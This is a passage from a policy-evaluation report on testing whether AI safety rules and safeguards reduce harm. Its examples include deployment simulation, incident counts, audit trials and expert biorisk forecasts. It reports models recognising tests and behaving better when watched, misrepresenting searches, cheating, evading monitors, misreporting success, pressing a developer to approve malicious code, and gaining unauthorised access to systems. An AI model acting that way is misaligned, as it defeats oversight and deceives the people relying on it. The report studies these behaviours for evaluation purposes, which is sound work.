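OpenAI has published the most direct check of this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in real conversations. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other, deployment simulation, took a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders counted the bad replies. After release,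 the same graders counted bad replies in real traffic.

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Challenging Prompts, the standard test, did so in 7, which is about what chance would give. A developer that relied on the standard test would often have expected an improvement when the rate actually rose.

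The simulation has limits too. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the production results. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

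Across three models, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so even a forecast of no change could produce a high correlation. A regulator cares more about whether the forecast predicts changes correctly. The study also used the same graders before and after release, so any mistakes they made both times would make the forecasts look more accurate. It measured misbehaviour rather than harm.

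Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were on average within about a factor of three of the production rates, and they identified the better of two OpenAI models 64 per cent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. These failures depend on situations that rarely occur in short public chats.

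In an account of its long-running models, OpenAI claims that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This is closer to what surrogacy requires, because it links a change in an indicator to a later change in the outcome. But the company rebuilt its monitoring in the same period, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Models that recognise tests

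Every indicator that comes from testing has a further weakness, because models increasingly recognise tests. A score then mixes two kinds of behaviour:

T = qR + (1 − q)D

where T is the share of test cases in which the model behaves safely, q the share in which it recognises the test, R its rate of safe behaviour when it does, and D its rate when it does not. If real users never look like a test, the rate in deployment is D. Suppose that R is 99 per cent and D is 80 per cent. If a new model recognises 90 per cent of test cases and the old one recognised 30 per cent, the score rises from about 86 to 97 per cent without any change in how the model treats users.

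There is now strong evidence that q is high. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99 to 100 per cent of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5 per cent of those from real conversations. It also labelled 5 per cent of the records from simulated deployments as tests, which is a good reason to prefer simulated deployments to standard tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that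 let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, that is, if R differs from D. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives some evidence on this. Using tools that read a model's internal states, investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticises the card for barely estimating whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need those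 estimates to correct the scores.

Small experiments suggest that the effect can be large. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a test from the system card for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers damped internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test in which adding one line that described the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. An evaluator who compared the two models only with that line included would overestimate how much safer the newer one is without it, because the line doubles the gap between their cheating rates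 from 23 to 46 percentage points.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The error in a test score therefore depends on what each model guesses the test is about, and no standard correction will remove it.

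Experts with access to the same models can disagree about why test results improved. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

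Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety.

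### Incident counts and mandatory reporting

Incident counts depend on detection and reporting as well as harm, although they seem closer to the outcome. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) consider these figures severe underestimates. The easiest way for a company to lower its own count is to search less. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts in which models had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

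A law that makes reporting mandatory can increase the number of reported events even while it reduces harm. If it reduces harmful events from 1,000 to 800 a year and raises the share that companies report from 10 to 40 per cent, the number of reported events rises from 100 to 320.

An evaluator can estimate the reporting rate by comparing the reports with an independent search. If investigators find 200 events from other sources and 80 of them also appear in the companies' reports, companies probably reported about 40 per cent of events. Dividing the 320 reports by 0.4 gives an estimated total of 800 events. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two sources are independent. If both mainly cover dramatic cases, the estimated total will be too low. The evaluator also needs to make this comparison for the period before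 the law, because the reporting rate under the law is weak evidence of the earlier rate.

### What near misses can show

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when a model gives a novice dangerous instructions and the novice's virus fails to grow. Near misses are more common than disasters, and each one can reveal which barrier failed and which one held. Anthropic's four incidents all happened because models had internet access after being told they did not. Evaluators could fix that without knowing how often it would lead to a disaster.

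To get from near misses to the risk of disaster, one has to know how often the remaining barriers fail:

P(disaster) = P(near miss) × P(remaining barriers fail | near miss)

A handful of near misses is too few to estimate the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. If each of four independent near misses had a 53 per cent chance of turning into a disaster, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none did. A rise in the number of near misses is also ambiguous, because it can happen when more people attempt attacks, when a better monitor detects more of them, or when a new safeguard turns disasters into near misses.

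Small accidents and disasters can also have different causes. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. An independent panel later found that the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But fewer slips and falls were weak evidence that an explosion was less likely. Similarly, a drop in rude or inaccurate chatbot replies may be unrelated to the chance that somebody uses a model to start an epidemic.

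### A study that could validate an AI indicator

A validation study should compare a safeguard change's effect on the indicator with its effect on the harm, so each observation has to be a change in a safeguard. Before releasing the change, the developer runs the tests being considered as indicators on the old and new versions. It deposits the results with an outside office, along with the exact questions, the versions of the model and its filters, and a forecast of how far the rate of harmful events will fall. The developer then gives the new version to a random half of its accounts for several weeks and keeps the other half on the old one. The difference in test results between the versions is the effect on the indicator, and the difference in the rate of harmful events between the two groups of accounts is the effect on the harm.

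The two halves of the accounts should be studied at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, so comparing different months could easily mislead. This design should not be used to test safeguards against the most dangerous requests, because a study does not justify leaving half of the accounts without them.

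The office has to count incidents after release at a constant rate of detection. It can draw the same number of random conversations each week, plant some known harmful ones among them, and apply an unchanged grader. If the grader catches 80 of 100 planted cases in March and 60 of 100 in June, then 48 detections in each month mean roughly 60 real cases in March and 80 in June. When the office has to replace a grader, it should run both versions on the same sample for a while.

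When a harm is rare, people also need to review the conversations the grader flags. Suppose 10 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A grader that catches 80 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest will flag 8 real cases and 50 false ones. A safeguard that halves the number of harmful conversations would reduce the total number of flags only from 58 to 54.

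Independent groups can do some of this measurement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in around 2 per cent of them and misrepresenting success in a similar share. That is over 150 cases of each, enough to detect the effect of a safeguard that halves them. For a harm that occurs in 10 of 100,000 sessions, the same sample would contain about one case, too few to detect a halving.

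One such result is not enough, so developers would have to repeat the study for many safeguards and models. If ten changes show a correlation of 0.7 between effects on the indicator and effects on the harm, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With thirty changes, it narrows to between 0.45 and 0.85. The analysts should also predict each developer's results using only data from the others, and check that predictions based on the indicator are more accurate than a forecast of no change. They need to repeat the validation with each new generation of models, particularly if the new models recognise more of the tests.

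No study of this kind can validate an indicator against epidemics, because there have been no AI-assisted epidemics. For the outside-testing law, the nearest measurable outcome is how many novices complete a harmless stand-in task in a randomised trial. If the large trials that METR proposes covered several safeguards, researchers could check whether refusal rates predict the fall in completions. If they do, developers could use the refusal rate as a surrogate for the hindering link between trials. The refusal rate would still not show whether fewer completions mean fewer epidemics, which depends on the harm link.

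## Measuring effects on harms that happen often enough to count

When a harm happens thousands of times a year, evaluators can count it directly instead of relying on a surrogate. AI contributes to several harms that may be this frequent, including fraud with cloned voices, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people), deceptive election content, and chatbot conversations that encourage self-harm. Evaluators still have to estimate what the count would have been without the policy, and there are five common ways to do this.

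| Design | Comparison | Main assumption | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised audits | Firms that an agency picks by lottery against firms it does not pick | Auditing some firms does not change what the others do | Checks on companion chatbots |
| Staggered introduction | Places that start early against places still waiting | The starting order is unrelated to how fast the harm is growing | Anti-fraud checks at banks |
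| Difference-in-differences | The change under a rule against the change elsewhere | Without the rule, the harm would have changed equally in both | State laws on election deepfakes |
| Interrupted time series | The harm after a rule starts against the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at that moment | A rule that covers everyone from the same day |
| Threshold comparison | Firms just above a legal cut-off against firms just below it | Firms cannot choose their side, and no other rule has the same cut-off | Duties for apps with over a million users |

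A regulator that can't reach everyone at once can choose the order by lottery, which turns a staggered introduction into a randomised trial. For example, a rule might require banks to phone customers before certain large transfers, with 10 of 40 banks starting every three months. For the first nine months, evaluators can compare fraud losses at banks that have started with those at banks still waiting. If fraudsters respond by targeting customers of the waiting banks, losses there will rise, and the rule will look better than it is.

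When a rule covers everyone from the same day, an interrupted time series may be the only option. The evaluator fits

Y = a + bt + cA

where Y is the rate of harm, t is time, and A is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. The estimated effect is c, the sudden jump. If harmful chatbot replies were rising by 2 per million each month, stood at 50 in the last month before a rule, and fell to 44 in the first month under it, the estimate is 44 − 52 = −8. If the developer also released a new model that month, this design can't show which of the two caused the fall.

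### How difference-in-differences works, and how it fails

Suppose that incidents of deceptive AI election content rise from 100 to 130 in a state with a new law, and from 90 to 150 in a state without one. Looking only at the first state, one would conclude that the law had failed. Difference-in-differences assumes that incidents there would also have risen by 60 without the law, to 160. The estimated effect is

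(130 − 100) − (150 − 90) = −30

or about 19 per cent fewer incidents than expected.

This depends on the two states having parallel trends, which means that incidents would have risen by the same amount in both if neither had passed a law. Suppose that in the year before the law, incidents rose by 10 in the first state and by 40 in the second. The difference between those increases was already 30, and it was still 30 after the law began, so the law may have had no effect. Evaluators should therefore compare trends over several earlier years before they trust an estimate, although trends that were parallel can still diverge later.

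The estimate also depends on whether the evaluator assumes that incidents would have grown by the same number or the same percentage in both states. If the percentage would have been the same, the first state would have reached 167 without the law, and the estimated effect is −37. The two assumptions can't both be right when the states start from different levels, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

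*Which Policy Works, and Where?* (Austin, Karim and colleagues, 2026) lists two further assumptions: that nobody reacts before the rule starts, and that the rule does not affect other jurisdictions. The second assumption fails if the law in the first state displaces incidents to the second. If 10 of the second state's 150 incidents happened there only because of the law, incidents there would have risen by 50 without it, and the same rise would have taken the first state to 150. The law would then have prevented 20 incidents in the first state and added 10 in the second, so the true reduction would be 10, a third of the estimate.

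When many states pass laws in different years, researchers often use a regression with two-way fixed effects. It removes lasting differences between states and changes that affect every state in the same year. But it also compares states that have just passed a law with states that passed one earlier. Suppose two states would each have 100 incidents every year without a law, and a law prevents 10 in its first year and 30 in its second. The first state's law starts in 2025 and the second's in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, incidents fall by 20 in the first state and by 10 in the second. Comparing the two suggests that the second state's law added 10 incidents. Newer methods avoid this error by using only states without a law as the comparison.

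Laws that start on the same day may also differ greatly. If one state bans deceptive deepfakes and another only requires a label, the average effect may not be close to the effect of either law. Austin and colleagues recommend also estimating the effect in each state, but this requires parallel trends in every state, whereas deviations from parallel trends can cancel out in an average.

With only a small number of states, it is hard to tell a law's effect from chance. Austin and colleagues tested statistical methods on made-up laws in real survey data, where the true effect was zero. Randomisation inference, which compares the original estimate with estimates from many random reassignments of the law, gave false alarms about 5 per cent of the time for average effects, as intended. The cluster jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one state left out at a time, gave too many false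 alarms when only a few states had the law or only a few lacked it.

### AI content in American election campaigns

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used two-way fixed effects to study state laws on AI in elections. Twenty-six US states passed such laws between 2019 and 2025. The researchers identified 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025 and collected text and images from their websites, emails and posts on X. Automated detectors gave each campaign a score from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (entirely AI content).

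Gueorguieva and colleagues estimated the effect of having a law in force at −0.018 across all candidates whose content they could measure, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.059 to 0.023, which is compatible with no effect. Federal candidates under a law scored 0.035 lower (interval −0.064 to −0.005). The researchers warn that these differences are "not evidence that the laws caused candidates to change their behavior".

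This caution is justified. Only 14 states changed status during the study, and the researchers dropped about 45 per cent of candidates because they found no usable content from them. The federal result probably rests on very few races, since regular House elections fall in even years and the 2023 and 2025 contests were special elections. Testing federal, state and municipal candidates separately also gives about a 14 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if no law has any effect.

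The study also does not show that the laws affected federal candidates more than state candidates. The estimate for state candidates was −0.026, close to the federal one, but its interval was wider and included zero. Chance could easily produce the gap between the two estimates.

In a separate analysis that relied more on differences between states, candidates under laws that prohibit some AI content had about 15 per cent more AI content than candidates under no law. Legislatures may be more likely to pass such laws where campaigns already use a lot of AI, so this result need not mean that prohibition increases AI content. Fixed effects are meant to remove that kind of difference.

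The largest problem is that the study measured all detectable AI content, while nearly all the laws target only deceptive content. A campaign website written with a chatbot's help raises the score but is usually legal. The researchers did not analyse video, so they would have missed a fake video of an opponent. Many of the laws require only a label, so a campaign could comply without using less AI. The researchers found no disclosure in a sample of 505 X posts with images that their detector had flagged, but they did not assess which images were deceptive enough to require it. The main estimate would therefore look much the same whether a law had eliminated deceptive deepfakes or had no effect on them.

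A study closer to the laws' purpose would collect advertisements and videos in the weeks before each election. People who don't know which states have laws would judge whether each item is deceptive, and the researchers would compare the number of deceptive items per candidate in states with and without laws.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Randomised studies of audits and inspections exist in other industries. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have yearly pollution audits. Normally, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

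- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms.

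Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and for one common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations is more than the legal limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

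Actual pollution was lower under the new system, but reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher because auditors had stopped hiding it. Anyone who relied on the auditors' reports would have concluded that the new system increased pollution.

Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those where pollution was just above the limit. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to severe action by the regulator.

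The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped. This interrupted time series within the randomised trial is weaker evidence than the main result, because auditors weren't randomly assigned to receive accuracy pay.

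### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no detectable effect on employment, sales or firms' survival.

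Levine's team used workers' compensation claims to measure injuries, since inspections do not change the reasons for filing them. They did not use the injury records that firms keep for the regulator, because inspectors often require firms to keep better records, which can make injuries appear to rise. After the federal regulator fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

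Levine calls the study a randomised controlled trial, but a Department of Labor review of it rates its evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew firms for inspection, so they chose comparison firms by industry, region and size. The department is right that this is weaker than comparing firms drawn at random from a list with the others on it, although the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections.

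A later federal study supports the result. The national regulator could not inspect every workplace on its list of especially dangerous workplaces, so it chose which to inspect at random, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection reduced serious injuries at a workplace by 9 per cent over the next five years. They also estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most. Choosing at random therefore prevents fewer injuries than good targeting could, but a regulator can limit this loss by targeting most of its inspections and allocating the rest at random.

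Neither inspection study measures how much the threat of inspection improves safety at firms that are never inspected. If that threat makes every firm more careful, the difference between inspected and uninspected firms understates the programme's total effect.

### What would carry over to AI audits

The Gujarat result matters for AI because the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers lets developers choose their own auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The version of the bill that the legislature considered bars financial ties between auditor and developer and payment that depends on the results, which removes one reason to mislead. But an auditor may still hope to be hired again, and the bill does not require anyone to repeat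 a sample of the auditor's work. Gujarat also had rules against dishonest auditors, but officials rarely checked their work.

There are too few frontier developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat, but an agency could randomise tests within each audit. Suppose auditors run 400 safety tests across all developers. The agency tells them that a second team may repeat 200 of these, chosen at random, and then quietly repeats 40 from each half. If the auditors' results are wrong in 4 of the 40 tests they knew might be repeated and in 12 of the other 40, the prospect of a check probably makes audits more accurate. This would not show whether more accurate audits reduce harm.

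A full trial is possible for products with many suppliers. An agency could list several hundred companion chatbots and assign half of them at random to auditors it chooses and pays. Separate researchers would then test how every chatbot responds to users who mention self-harm, and survey users about what happened to them. The survey is necessary because better replies may not reduce harm to users, just as the fall in pollution at Gujarat's factories may not have reduced illness among people living nearby.

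Audits also need to have consequences if they are to reduce harm. The most polluting plants in Gujarat had reason to expect a closure notice or the loss of their power supply, whereas the Belfer Center researchers found only one case in which a published AI safety finding led to binding government action. If nobody acts on the findings, a trial of AI audits could show no effect even if the auditors are excellent. Evaluators should therefore record what the regulator does with each finding.

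### Why the state frontier laws make a poor natural experiment

The American frontier AI laws have staggered start dates, so an evaluator might hope to compare California with New York and Illinois during 2026, and all three with the rest of the country after that. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's final RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

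Comparing states with and without these laws would not work because the same few developers serve every state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which is "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". A developer that makes a model safer to comply with California's SB 53 will probably release the same model in Texas. If the change reduces harmful replies by 20 per cent in both states, a comparison between them will show no effect.

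The legal thresholds are not much more useful. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A threshold comparison would need many developers that had trained such a model and had revenue of, say, $400 million to $600 million, and there are probably very few. A company whose revenue triples each year would pass through that range in about four months.

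Even with enough companies, comparing those just above and below the $500 million threshold would measure the combined effect of all three laws, because they share that threshold. Threshold comparisons suit programmes that cover thousands of sites. For example, the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* used both a threshold comparison and a randomised trial to study federal workplace inspections.

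The incident reports will not help outsiders compare developers either. California has to publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the Illinois bill requires a similar summary from 2029. The deadlines for reporting an incident also differ, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois.

Even a clear fall in fraud or harmful chatbot replies would be little evidence of whether the laws serve their main purpose, preventing catastrophes. Under SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

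### How to evaluate the EU ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. This ban is easier to evaluate than the frontier laws because it targets a specific harm with identifiable victims, and people outside the EU can serve as a comparison. The claim to test is that fewer people in the EU become victims each year than would without the ban if other laws on intimate images stayed the same.

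The main study would be a difference-in-differences comparison between EU countries and countries that have no similar ban at any point during the study. Researchers would run the same anonymous survey in every country twice a year. They should ask people what happened to them, not whether they reported it, because publicity about the ban may encourage more victims to report. Some victims never learn that an image exists, so the survey should also ask whether people have made or received such images.

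The ban has already started, so researchers have to reconstruct how common the harm was before it. The first survey can ask about each half-year since the start of 2025. People tend to forget older events, which would make the harm seem to be growing. If people in comparison countries forget at the same rate, comparing the countries removes much of this error. The baseline should end before the summer of 2026, because EU lawmakers adopted the ban months before it applied and some apps may have left early.

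The survey has to be large. If 1 per cent of people are victims in a year and the ban reduces this to 0.7 per cent, researchers need about 32,000 respondents in each of four groups (the EU and the comparison countries, before and after the ban) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The rate might be higher among teenage girls. If it fell from 5 to 3.5 per cent, about 6,200 respondents per group would be enough.

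Adding respondents can't make up for having too few countries. The ban applies to all EU members from the same day, and an unrelated event could affect them all at once, so a cautious analyst would treat the EU as a single unit. With nine comparison countries, the EU would have the largest fall one time in ten by chance alone. Reducing that chance to one in twenty requires at least 19 comparison countries.

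Measuring a second outcome can help rule out other explanations. The same survey could ask about real intimate images shared without consent, which the ban does not cover. If both kinds of image become rarer to the same degree, the cause may be better teaching in schools or tougher policing. The ban is a more plausible explanation if only the AI-made images become rarer.

To find out why the number of victims changed, researchers should also check the apps every week, connecting from inside and outside the EU to record which ones still offer the service and accept payment. They would not create any images. Apps that leave the EU may shut down everywhere, which would reduce harm in the comparison countries too and make the ban look less effective than it is. Researchers would see this in the weekly checks and could then rely more on an interrupted time series.

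Authorities probably can't act against every app at once, so they could deal with the most harmful ones immediately and randomise the order of the rest. The evaluator should look at total use as well as use of the apps that authorities have closed. Suppose that visits to the first group of apps fall from 1 million to 200,000 a month, while visits to the others rise from 2 million to 2.5 million. Visits to the first group have fallen by 80 per cent, but total visits have fallen by only 10 per cent. People can also switch to general-purpose image models or to software on their own computers, which counts of visits to these apps would miss, so the number of victims in the survey should remain the main outcome, even if the app data arrive much sooner.

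## Estimating effects on catastrophes that have not happened

No AI-assisted epidemic has occurred, so evaluators cannot test the harm link of the outside-testing law by counting epidemics. They have to rely on expert forecasts and on risk models, which build an estimate from smaller pieces. Neither measures the law's effect, but researchers can check parts of both against evidence.

### How long waiting would take

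A government could pass the law and wait to see whether any epidemic follows. If the yearly rate of human-made epidemics is λ and never changes, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT). To say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.4 per cent a year, the quiet period must be so long that a world with exactly that rate would get through it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−0.004T) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ 0.004 ≈ 750 years

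Ten quiet years would rule out only yearly risks above about 26 per cent.

It takes less time to choose between two particular rates. Suppose that the risk is either 0.4 per cent a year because a set of safety measures works, or 1.5 per cent because it doesn't. Each quiet year is slightly more likely under the lower rate, and after T such years the evidence favours the lower rate by

e^(−0.004T) ÷ e^(−0.015T) = e^(0.011T)

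This ratio reaches 20 to 1 when T = ln 20 ÷ 0.011, or about 270 years. A single epidemic during that time would count 3.75 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, and cancelling that out would take another 120 years without one.

Watching more countries would not shorten the wait, because these rates already cover the whole world. The calculations also assume that AI models, attackers and defences stay the same for centuries.

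### What biosecurity experts expect

Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain probability estimates from people who know a subject. The largest such study of AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under various conditions.

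| Condition | Median expert estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with a package of mitigations | 0.4% |

The package required AI developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and to protect the models against attempts to get around their refusals. It also legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On the experts' figures, the package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89 per cent.

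The study's abstract gives the 1.5 and 0.4 per cent figures but not the 1.25, so a reader could easily subtract numbers from different scenarios. The comparable figures are 1.25 and 0.4 per cent, and it would take about 350 years of observation to tell them apart.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a measured effect

The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is a difference between two answers to a questionnaire. Experts who read that companies have put safeguards in place may assume that the safeguards work, and their answers would then reflect that assumption. The result also can't show how much of the fall comes from the AI safeguards and how much from DNA screening. The package did not include outside testing, so using these figures for the outside-testing law would require a further estimate of how much the law strengthens safeguards.

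A forecast of risk if a measure is adopted also reflects what adoption implies about the world. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the cautious one, the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent and governments have an 80 per cent chance of adopting the measure. In the careless one, the risk is 1.5 per cent and the chance of adoption is 20 per cent. The measure itself has no effect. A logical forecaster would still give a risk of 0.7 per cent if governments adopt it and 1.3 per cent if they don't, because adoption is a sign of the cautious future. The bias can also make a measure look worse than it is, if governments adopt it only after a frightening attack.

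Researchers can reduce this problem by asking experts to imagine that a lottery decides whether governments adopt the measure. They can also ask a random half of the experts about a scenario with the measure and the other half about one without it, so that nobody feels pressed to give a lower number the second time. The answers would then be better estimates of what experts believe the measure does, though still not evidence that the experts are right.

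Medians can also mislead. If three experts put the risk at 1, 2 and 9 per cent without a measure, and at 1, 2 and 0.5 per cent with it, the median falls from 2 to 1 per cent even though two of the three expect no effect. A study should therefore report the change each expert predicts.

### Checking forecasters against the laboratory trial

Researchers can rarely compare such forecasts with an outcome, but they could for the trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

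| Median prediction | Complete the core tasks with internet only | Complete them with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the actual rates, those of the people who knew most about viruses were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' medians lay between the two. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Their order stayed the same in more than 75 per cent of repeated random samples from the responses, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

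How accurate the forecasts look also depends on whether they are judged on the relative effect of AI or on the success rate. The virologists' medians imply that AI multiplies success by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The trial's estimate was 0.79, so the virologists were closest on the relative effect, although they badly overestimated how many novices would succeed. The overall medians imply a ratio of about 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted 27 per cent success rate with AI, because at that rate about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, and only four did.

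Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents, and safeguards against misuse can't prevent those. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

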